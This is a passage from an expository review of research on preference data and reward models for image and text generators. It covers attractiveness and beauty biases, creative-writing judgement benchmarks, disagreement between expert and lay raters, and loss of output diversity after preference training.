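Mannering and colleagues tested whether an attractive face makes people rank a whole picture higher. They recruited 47 people through Prolific and showed them 20 sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, and everyone then rated how attractive each face was.

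The researchers compared the two real photographs in each set, because neither could contain a generator's mistakes. Under both instructions, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, and this tendency was stronger when they ranked by aesthetic preference. This is direct evidence about raters, since it doesn't depend on an encoder or on the quality of a generator's images. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

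The researchers also used the answers to simulate a leaderboard. They matched real faces with an average attractiveness of 34 out of 100 against generated faces averaging 68. The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning 67 per cent of comparisons. When the researchers selected real faces that were more attractive than the generated ones (64 against 54), the real faces led by 12 points. The researchers designed these contests to show what could happen, and warn that the results don't measure how distorted any existing leaderboard is.

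Researchers tested the reward models by editing 100 portraits, strengthening or weakening one of 40 features at a time. Of these features, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). CLIP and the LAION predictor didn't show this pattern, so the reward models built on CLIP probably didn't get it from their encoder. Editing one feature can accidentally change others, but HPSv3 also tended to give unedited photographs higher scores when the people in them were more attractive (a correlation of 0.35).

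ImageReward had the lowest correlation of the five preference models, at 0.30, possibly because its annotators' instructions gave the least weight to personal taste. But optimizing for ImageReward in the ReNO experiment still turned most of the non-White subjects White.

Mannering and colleagues then used ReNO with HPSv2.1 on a request for "a photo of an unattractive face". With the generator PixArt-α, the average attractiveness score predicted by a separate network rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score also rose as the pictures stopped matching the request, although HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward a match.

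In a smaller test with 300 portraits, 61 men became women and only three women became men, and nearly everyone whose apparent age changed became younger. This may help explain the video results, where training on HPSv2.1 produced many more women although its score barely favoured them. The training may have made faces conventionally prettier, so more of them looked like women.

Asking raters about image quality instead of aesthetic preference is a cheap remedy, but it only reduces the effect. For existing reward models, the researchers propose correcting the score S using the predicted attractiveness A:

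$$\hat S = S + aA + b.$$

They choose the constants a and b to make the following as small as possible:

$$\|S-\hat S\|^2+\lambda\, I(A;\hat S).$$

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second contains the mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about the score from knowing the attractiveness, and is zero if they would learn nothing. The constant λ balances the two terms. The researchers set the correction using 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and tested it on 9,000 others. The correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

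The correction needs little computing, but it depends on a network that rates people's looks. That network has learned the taste of the people who supplied its training ratings, and someone could misuse it to rank real people. The correction may also penalize real improvements in quality. If a better generator draws clearer eyes and skin, and viewers find the faces more attractive as a result, the correction lowers the scores of those pictures too. Mannering and colleagues tested the corrected scores on finished pictures but didn't train a generator on them.

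### Ugly, sad and abstract pictures

Guo and colleagues tested requests for pictures that most people wouldn't find beautiful. They took 300 ordinary captions and had an AI model add features that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Image generators made a picture from each original caption and another from its altered version. Reward models then chose which of the two pictures better fitted the altered caption. The researchers checked these choices against another AI model's answers, which agreed well with people's judgements.

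| Model | Chose the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv2.1 and PickScore started from CLIP, and ImageReward started from BLIP, so the encoder can't explain why they did worse. HPSv3 uses a newer encoder, so CLIP isn't a proper control for it. But HPSv3 picked the wrong picture more than half the time, which suggests a bias against the requested look rather than just a failure to understand it.

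The test can't separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the pictures they had seen. PickScore may have done better than HPS because PickScore's raters had typed the requests themselves. Somebody who wants an ugly picture will probably vote for the ugly one, whereas HPSv2's annotators judged other people's requests and put quality first. The collections differ in many other ways, though, so this is only a plausible explanation.

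The results were similar for emotions. The researchers took pictures of happy people and edited them to look sad, angry or frightened while trying to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt was for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the edited picture higher than the original 44 per cent of the time for sadness, 32 per cent for fear and 19 per cent for anger. The corresponding figures for BLIP were 95, 79 and 96 per cent.

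Training can pass these preferences on to a generator. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. For about 64 per cent of the altered requests, its picture fitted the request no better than the one it had made from the ordinary caption. It also drew happy faces more clearly than standard Flux, but angry, frightened and sad ones less clearly. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore showed no clear drop in how often it followed the altered requests, which is consistent with PickScore's better result in the table.

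The scores are also low for a lot of existing art. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while AI-generated pictures that it rates highly often get 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have put them tenth of 12 on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. Many of the paintings were abstract, but clearly composed scenes also scored low.

In another test, Guo and colleagues used 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or extreme exposure, and generated a clean picture of each subject. HPSv3 rated the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, even when the description specified the effect.

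Artists use these effects on purpose. Blur can show movement, and the Dadaists used ugliness to confront the horror of the First World War. An artist who asks for a frightened face and keeps getting a calm one may not be able to fix this by describing the fear more clearly, if training has pushed the generator toward calm faces because they score better. Guo and colleagues worry that people will settle for what the generator offers and gradually come to prefer it, which they call "reversed alignment". They didn't study users, so this is a prediction.

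They accept that a generator may aim for broad appeal when the request doesn't specify a style. They object to overriding a clear request, which some generators do much less than others. Flux Krea, which its developers trained to suit their own taste instead of an average, followed the altered requests best of the Flux versions. It also started from a less processed version of Flux and may have had lighter training, so its narrower taste isn't the only possible reason. Google's Nano Banana changed its pictures more than the other nine generators did when the request called for it. It also makes conventionally beautiful pictures, so the same generator can do both.

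## Creative writing: readers' votes, professional judgement and disagreement

Gwern Branwen gave up on training a poetry generator because poems took too long to rate and could be flawed in too many different ways. Researchers who collect judgements of writing still have this problem. Their judges have included readers on an internet forum, annotators trained to use a scoring guide, graduates of creative writing courses, and the editors and juries who decide what gets published. In one experiment, trained writers and general readers made opposite choices in the same comparison.

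### Stories that forum readers voted for

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, one user posts an idea for a story, others reply with stories based on it, and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses these votes to form 43,827 pairs of stories for training reward models and 2,480 for testing them. People wrote all the stories, which average about 550 words in the test set.

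Raw vote counts are misleading because a story posted early has longer to collect votes. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. Each story needed at least ten votes, and the winner needed a clear lead. The longer story won in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

To test these rules, they trained small reward models on less carefully filtered votes. A model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule reached only about 65 per cent accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but without the length correction, reached 70 per cent and usually chose the longer story. The test pairs had passed through all the filters, which favours models trained on similarly filtered data, but a preference for length would be a fault in any judge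 of fiction.

The best Bradley–Terry model trained on the full LitBench collection predicted 78 per cent of the test votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the language models not trained on these votes, predicted 73 per cent.

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see what the winners had in common. Many had a twist or a good joke, while the losers were often dry or hard to follow. Grammatical mistakes rarely explained the result. Fiction readers may like twists in general, or the preference may come from reading very short stories on a forum, where a punchline works well.

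Fein and colleagues also checked whether the learned taste applied outside Reddit. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to select the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. When 46 crowdworkers in the United States and Britain compared these two stories, they preferred the higher-scoring one 57 per cent of the time and the lower-scoring one 41 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that the training generalises. It does, but weakly, since each pair had the widest score gap available among the 64 stories.

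Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and the researchers say their collection reflects the consensus of those groups. The votes also aren't independent, because Reddit usually shows popular replies near the top, much like the sorted song lists in the Music Lab experiment. The timing rule removes the advantage of posting first, but not the advantage of a few lucky early votes.

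### Writing without obvious mistakes

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested whether automatic judges can recognise the better of two texts when neither is obviously wrong. Their collection, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from eulogies and slogans to martial-arts fiction. An automatic filter first removed about 15 per cent of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the request.

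Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then had eight hours of training in a shared scoring guide. A score of 3 meant a text was original and good enough to publish, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 1 meant formulaic. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The first condition is weak because three people who each prefer one of two texts always produce a majority, so a pair can fail it only if at least one annotator gives both texts the same score.

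The controls for correctness and length also seem loose. The preferred English texts vary three times as much in length as the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if the texts in every pair were closely matched. The guide's description of a score of 1 includes texts in the wrong language, so some pairs may still differ in correctness as well as style.

The researchers tested seven reward models and 14 general language models. Four of the reward models were the usual single-score kind, and the other three were generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing.

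| Kind of judge | Models | Average, English | Average, Chinese | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward models | 4 | 52% | 53% | 62.6% (English) |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 67% | 62% | 81.8% (English) |
| General language models | 14 | 55% | 52% | 68.7% (English) |

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models used in RLHF have mostly learned to detect errors, and that judging style may require explicit reasoning. They compare the single-score models' average of 52.7 per cent with 81.8 per cent for generative models, but 81.8 per cent is the best result from one model in one language. The three generative models average about 65 per cent over both languages. In English, the other two generative models did no better than the best single-score model.

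Single-score models may still be able to learn literary taste, despite the near-chance results. One of the four, AceMath, was built for mathematics, and a single-score model trained on LitBench's stories reached 78 per cent on that collection. The published table lists identical English results for AceMath and a much larger model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, in seven of eight genres. This looks like a copying error, which makes it less certain that larger models do no better.

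Accuracy varied widely between genres, but some of the most extreme figures come from very few pairs. AceMath scored 61.5 per cent on Chinese role-playing and 18.2 per cent on Chinese poetry. The percentages in the table fit 11 Chinese poetry pairs, so 18.2 per cent would be two right answers.

On English scripts, 13 of the 14 general language models agreed with the annotators less than half the time. Three agreed only 17.4 per cent of the time, which fits four right answers out of 23. A model that guessed would do this badly about once in 770 attempts, so these models seem to prefer the scripts that the annotators rejected. The benchmark had only four English annotators, so it may partly reflect a few people's idea of a good script.

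### Whether a judge should explain its choice

LitBench is a better test of written reasoning because Fein and colleagues trained generative reward models on the same votes with and without reasoning. Adding reasoning lowered accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent. Larger versions recovered some of the loss, reaching 74 per cent. The models learned from reasoning written by GPT-4.1, and better explanations might have led to higher accuracy.

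In WritingPreferenceBench, general language models designed to reason at length did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 matched the annotators on 48 per cent of the English pairs, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length, matched them on 69 per cent. The success of one generative reward model could therefore come from its training data or the model it started from, rather than its reasoning.

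Reasoning might lower accuracy if readers respond to qualities that are hard to describe. A judge that must justify its choice may give too much weight to plot or imagery, which are easy to write about, and too little to a voice that readers enjoyed.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's preferences is missing from written criteria. Their collection, CreativePreferences, has 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts. All these judgements are choices people had already made, such as editors' selections, prizes, book deals, upvotes and academic citations. The researchers divided them into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields.

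They divide the preference for a text X into four parts:

$$P(X)=V(X)+A(X)+T(X)+\epsilon(X).$$

V is the verifiable part, which a computer program can check. For a story, this might be a measure of how the action rises from paragraph to paragraph. A is the articulable part, which a language model can judge from a written description. One example is whether the sentences have a good rhythm when read aloud. T is the tacit part, which the criteria don't capture but a model can learn from examples. The last term, ε, contains random noise and personal preference.

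The researchers estimate the parts by comparing three predictors. The first uses only the results of programs, and the second also uses a language model's answers to written criteria. The third is a language model trained on the full texts and people's past choices, with the criterion scores available too. The measure of accuracy is AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen unfavoured one. Guessing gives 0.5, so

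$$\text{articulable share}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}}-0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}}-0.5}.$$

For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, the criteria score 0.665 and the full model scores 0.792. These are 0.165 and 0.292 above the 0.5 baseline, so the articulable share is 57 per cent.

This comparison would be unfair if the researchers had simply failed to think of enough criteria. They used four automatic methods to search for more, and increasing the number from eight to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665. To estimate what they had missed, they borrowed a technique that ecologists use to count animals. If G is the gain from the latest round of searching and μ is the proportion of its proposals that were new, they put the remaining gain at no more than about

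$$G\,\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

For example, if the latest round added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, further searching should add at most 0.001. This assumes that searches find the most useful criteria first. The estimated ceiling for the Reddit stories is 0.668.

Clues unrelated to the writing could also inflate the full model's score. Removing the effect of about 70 such clues lowered its AUC by 0.05, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that the AUC would eventually settle at 0.73. With that figure and the 0.668 ceiling, the articulable share would be about 73 per cent instead of 57. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which clues the researchers count as irrelevant.

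In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, written criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference. In fiction, humour and academic peer review, they captured between 61 and 85 per cent. Criteria such as misdirection captured about 85 per cent of the predictable preference in Reddit votes on jokes, more than the researchers expected.

In fiction, criteria predicted editors' best-of lists as well as the full model did, so there was no gap between the two. Across the fields, votes by large communities had the biggest gaps and experts' selections the smallest. Editors may share standards that are easier to state than a crowd's taste, which may combine many unwritten habits. The full model may also have had more to learn from in the crowd's votes.

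"Tacit" may be too strong a word for what is missing. When two people examined texts with large gaps, they often pointed to clear writing, a twist or novelty, which they could name but found hard to define more precisely. A language model given a single story may also be unable to judge its novelty, because novelty depends on what other people have written. Spangher and colleagues claim only to have found a gap, not that it consists of tacit knowledge.

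The gap can still affect which story an automatic judge selects. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria picked a scene between a master and apprentice with plenty of dialogue and rising tension, while the full model picked a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Nobody had voted on these generated stories. In a separate test on stories that Reddit users had voted on, when the two made different choices, the full model picked the community's favourite 1.5 times as often as the criteria did.

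### Trained writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and 516 general readers to judge the same texts. The general readers had college degrees and were recruited through Prolific in the United States and Britain.

The trained writers also wrote the human texts, passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages for each author. Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage without being told which was which. They chose the better-written one and, in a separate test, the one closer to the author's style. They had to explain each choice briefly in writing. The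 trained writers never judged their own work.

The researchers then fine-tuned separate versions of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors and repeated the comparisons. They report the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the underlying votes. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI text, then

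$$\mathrm{OR}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

An odds ratio of 0.13 corresponds to 27 per cent of choices, a preference for human writing of nearly three to one rather than eight to one. The other ratios convert as follows:

| AI text chosen as | By trained writers | By general readers |
|---|---|---|
| better written, ordinary AI | 27% | 57% |
| closer in style, ordinary AI | 29% | 51% |
| better written, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
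| closer in style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

The clearest split was over the quality of the ordinary AI passages, where trained writers preferred the human text and general readers preferred the AI text. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, though general readers still favoured it more strongly. The fine-tuning trained the AI to imitate published books and used no preference votes.

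The trained writers were less likely to choose an ordinary AI passage when detection software was more confident that a machine had written it. The general readers didn't share this aversion. The density of clichés explained about 16 per cent of the effect among trained writers, and almost none after fine-tuning. Recognising clichés may be part of what expertise adds, since a phrase that an experienced reader has met many times can seem fresh to an occasional reader.

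But the trained writers' judgements may also reflect the taste of a particular group. They had studied in similar programmes, and the human passages they judged came from their peers, so they might have preferred that kind of prose even to good writing from elsewhere. The first comparison also used models from 2024, so it doesn't show how much the two groups would disagree about the default prose of current models.

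### Where professional designers differ

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) tried to separate disagreement about taste from disagreement about competence. Their experiment gives evidence about both kinds of disagreement, though it covers visual work rather than writing. Twenty-eight freelance professionals from 13 countries judged AI-generated web pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The researchers planned for five evaluators in each area. For each request, the evaluators compared every pair of the four outputs, explained their choices, and then rated each output from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal.

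The evaluators agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal. They usually agreed when an output had unreadable text or a confused layout, but once an output was competent, they explained their judgements more in terms of personal taste. One evaluator called an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another said it "rather looks cheap".

The researchers also compared three stages of work, from first ideas (ideation) through a developed design (mockup) to final corrections (refinement). They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the outputs identically. Five people ranking at random would still average about 0.2, so the figures are easier to interpret as an average correlation between two people's rankings. With m evaluators, that correlation is

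$$\bar r=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}.$$

Assuming five evaluators per area, it gives:

| | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images: W | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Advertising images: average correlation | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Landing pages: W | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |
| Landing pages: average correlation | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Evaluators agreed more about advertising images as the task narrowed to details such as lettering. Their agreement about landing pages, the front pages of websites, fell after the first stage. By the last stage, all four models produced usable pages, and evaluators relied more on personal preference to explain their rankings.

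Hopkins and colleagues argue that developers should make models reliable where professionals agree and easy to steer where they differ. This is sensible advice, but low agreement about landing pages doesn't prove that professionals' tastes differ. The four models' ratings didn't differ significantly at the last two stages, so the pages may have been so close in quality that evaluators chose almost at random and found reasons afterwards.

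### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

The experiment with trained writers and general readers is a good argument for averaging. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for the quality of the ordinary AI passages was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers, so one general reader's choice barely helps predict another's.

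But 19 general readers judged each pair, compared with three trained writers. A standard formula from psychological testing estimates how closely the average verdict of k people would match that of another panel of the same size from the same group:

$$R=\frac{k\kappa}{1+(k-1)\kappa}.$$

This gives about 0.62 for 19 general readers and 0.68 for three trained writers. The general readers' average was nearly as repeatable as the trained writers', even though individual general readers hardly agreed with each other. Much of their disagreement could come from haste or indifference, in which case averaging would reveal a preference that is hard to see in individual votes.

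Fein and colleagues add that literary tastes are more alike than people often suppose. They cite the similar reading lists of writing programmes and 1982 research in which expert writers largely agreed on how to rank poems and prose. The success of automatic judges also gives some support to averaging votes, because no model could predict purely random ones.

However, the two panels favour opposite sides on average. If a developer pooled the votes of all 22 people who judged each pair, the ordinary AI text would win about 53 per cent of them, a near tie that describes neither group. Here the difference between the groups reflects taste, and a developer who discards it can't choose which group to serve.

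Averaging votes is therefore reasonable within a group whose members want roughly the same thing, but much harder to justify across groups that consistently want different things. Education is only one possible way to divide readers. The 516 general readers may themselves include groups with strong opposing tastes, which would also produce a low kappa. Asking the same readers to judge some pairs again would help distinguish opposing tastes from indifference, since readers with firm tastes would repeat their choices and indifferent ones often wouldn't.

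Despite its size, CreativePreferences can't settle the question, because its leftover term combines noise with personal preference. The tacit part that Spangher and colleagues measure is a shared preference that a model can predict from the text. WritingPreferenceBench gives even less information about individual taste, because its annotators learned a common scoring guide and the researchers removed many close comparisons.

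### Training a writer on readers' votes

In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used LitBench to train a text generator. They describe LitBench as annotated by experts, although its labels are Reddit votes. They also used about 6,000 preference examples for Chinese greetings, such as wedding wishes. Their judge writes criteria suited to the request, then chooses between two texts. Its largest version, with 8 billion parameters, reached 80.7 per cent on LitBench.

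For each request, the generator wrote six texts, and the judge compared each with another of the six. A win added 2 points and a loss subtracted 2. The researchers also deducted 5 points if the generator failed to plan a long text or wrote a plan for a short one, and up to 5 more for a text of unsuitable length. The planning rule therefore affected the score more than the judge's comparison did, since a win and a loss differed by 4 points.

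Training raised the 8-billion-parameter generator's score on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, from 77.11 to 82.42 out of 100, and its score in the literature and art category from 73.68 to 80.80. The share of greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0 to 93.6 per cent. Wei and colleagues take these results as evidence that the generator learned to match human preferences in both long and short writing.

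However, an AI critic gave the WritingBench scores, and five of the benchmark's six categories cover practical writing such as finance and law. The published table also gives the same starting model 77.11 in one place and 75.56 in another, so scores can differ by a point or two without this training. The planning and length rules may also explain some of the improvement. To find out how much the judge contributed, the researchers would need to train another version on those rules alone and have readers compare its stories with UniCreative's.

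## Whether training on preferences makes creative work more alike

UniCreative learned from the texts its judge preferred. If a judge usually prefers one kind of story, a generator trained this way will write more of that kind and less of everything else. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for a severe loss of variety, because the generator keeps returning to its most common outputs, or modes.

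Preference training could make creative work more alike because of the optimisation or because of the votes. In the love-song example, a weak KL penalty turned a 60 per cent majority into 98 per cent of the output. The same would happen to a slight majority preference for any other kind of song. Separately, if people tend to vote for whatever is most familiar, training pushes the generator towards the most ordinary things it can make, even if raters have no other reason to prefer them.

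A stronger penalty, or the split penalty that Slocum and colleagues proposed, addresses the problem in the optimisation. It would weaken the effect of a taste for the familiar but not remove it, because the votes would still favour familiar work.

### Measuring the taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this taste typicality bias. They cite psychological research, including Zajonc's experiments on repeated exposure, and write the reward for a text y as

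$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\epsilon.$$

The first term is how good the text really is, and ε is noise. In the middle term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of the text under a base model, which is a language model trained only to imitate a large collection of writing. Typical text therefore has a high probability. The constant α measures how much raters favour typical text, and is zero if they don't.

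To estimate α, the researchers needed pairs of answers that differed in typicality but not in quality. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings in HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They measured each answer's typicality with two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

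The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. This means that an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival won about 59 per cent of the time.

The comparison of equally correct answers is good evidence that typical answers get higher ratings, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear answer may be both more typical and more helpful than a muddled one, and the estimated bias would then include a preference for clarity. In four more collections, the base models gave the preferred text the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those comparisons didn't control for correctness, and the labels in one collection came from GPT-4.

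People may also want more novelty from a story than from a chatbot's answer or a summary. The winning stories in LitBench often had a twist, which suggests that forum readers don't simply vote for the most predictable text.

### How a small bias grows

Putting this reward into the formula for the trained generator's optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

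Suppose a base model writes a story about a lighthouse keeper twice as often as an equally good one about a beekeeper. If raters have no typicality bias, γ is 1 and training leaves the odds at 2 to 1. The odds become 4 to 1 at γ = 2 and 32 to 1 at γ = 5. When answers are equally good, typicality bias therefore favors the more typical one. Zhang and colleagues expect this to matter most in tasks such as creative writing, where many answers are equally good.

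The estimate of 0.57 has to be divided by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text before it is used in this formula. It comes from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. For stories of 200 tokens, α is therefore 0.57/200, or about 0.003. At β = 0.1, γ is then only 1.03, and the odds rise from 2:1 to 2.04:1.

The bias could still have a large effect, because stories can differ much more in typicality than these two. If a base model writes two kinds of story equally often, one kind is more typical by a standard deviation, and raters lean towards it as they did in HelpSteer, that kind wins 59 per cent of votes. By the love-song calculation, a model trained at β = 0.1 then writes it 97 per cent of the time. The model moves so far in the direction of the raters' bias because the penalty is weak. The HelpSteer figures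 don't show how much rival kinds of story differ in typicality, so nobody can calculate the real effect on fiction from them.

### Asking for five stories and their probabilities

Verbalized Sampling changes only the prompt, so the model needs no further training. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with its probability, and can ask for only unlikely ones, with probabilities below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model asked for one joke will give its most likely joke, but if asked for several jokes with their probabilities, it will give its most likely set, which may be closer to the variety in the text it was first trained on.

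In one test, a model had to write stories beginning "Without a goodbye". Given an ordinary request, it wrote three in which a woman called Elara had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote stories featuring a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary requests did, according to software that compares meanings. Zhang and colleagues also recruited 30 people for each task through Prolific, who rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

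| | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for five jokes at once gave most of the improvement, but asking for five stories at once gave almost none, so the probabilities seem to have helped with stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for many answers. For example, on simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o reached 90 per cent coverage with up to 50 answers to a plain request, and 84 per cent when it also had to give probabilities.

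The people on Prolific rated variety, while an AI judge rated quality. The standard version of Verbalized Sampling lowered the judge's scores somewhat, though less for larger models. More elaborate versions, such as one that first asks the model to think step by step, raised the scores for the larger models.

### How alike the outputs are

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early controlled comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, the stage that usually comes before it, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. A 7-billion-parameter model trained each way wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The RLHF version's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning, but contradicted each other about as often as the other version's. Initial tests on general instructions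 showed no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because the measures work best on short texts.

Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which reduced variety further. The formula for the optimum predicts the opposite, so a weak penalty can't fully explain the loss in their model. Training may lose variety on the way to the optimum for reasons the formula leaves out.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for sameness in a much wider range of requests. They took 100 open-ended requests people had typed to chatbots, such as one for a motto, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. Software scored how similar each pair of responses was in meaning, with 1 for the closest match. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with averages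 between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that responses to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to one question will look alike next to answers about different subjects. They compared pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs still passed that score two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but less than the first comparison suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that its 0.1 to 0.2 figure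 isn't a matched baseline.

When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. The figure was 90.2 per cent for the 2,150 responses in the original study. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

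Neither study compares models before and after preference training, so neither shows that votes caused the sameness. The similarity between different models gives a clue about the mechanism, because strong optimisation alone could push each model towards a different favourite. If raters everywhere prefer familiar text, and the models learned what is familiar from much the same web pages, preference training would push them all in the same direction. But the models could also resemble each other because they shared training data or learned from each other's outputs.

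Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each pair in a set of responses. Reward models matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which of two similarly good responses was better. In those cases, a small scoring error could decide which style becomes dominant.

This evidence is all about text. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, mentions "the Midjourney look" as a sign of the same problem in images, but doesn't measure it. The drop in the number of ethnic groups in Cai and colleagues' videos measures variety in who appears, not in style or story. MusicRL's listeners compared music clips from different systems, which can't show whether one system's clips had become more alike. A direct test would be to generate a dozen songs for the same request before preference training and a dozen after, then ask people how different the songs in each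 set sound from one another.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

Two groups measured variety after each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues measured it in poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. Olmo's developers trained one line of versions, Think, to write out its reasoning before answering, and another, Instruct, to answer directly. The table gives the share of the base model's variety that remained after each stage.

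| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, poems | 46% | 24% | – |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |

In all three rows, the largest loss came before DPO, when the models were imitating examples and had not yet been trained on votes. Tulu's diversity score fell from 45.4 to 20.8 per cent in supervised fine-tuning, then to 10.8 per cent in DPO. The raters' taste for familiar text can therefore explain at most about 10 of the 35 points lost, unless it also influenced the choice of examples. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' claim that typicality bias is central to mode collapse, although DPO still removed nearly half of the variety that remained after fine-tuning.

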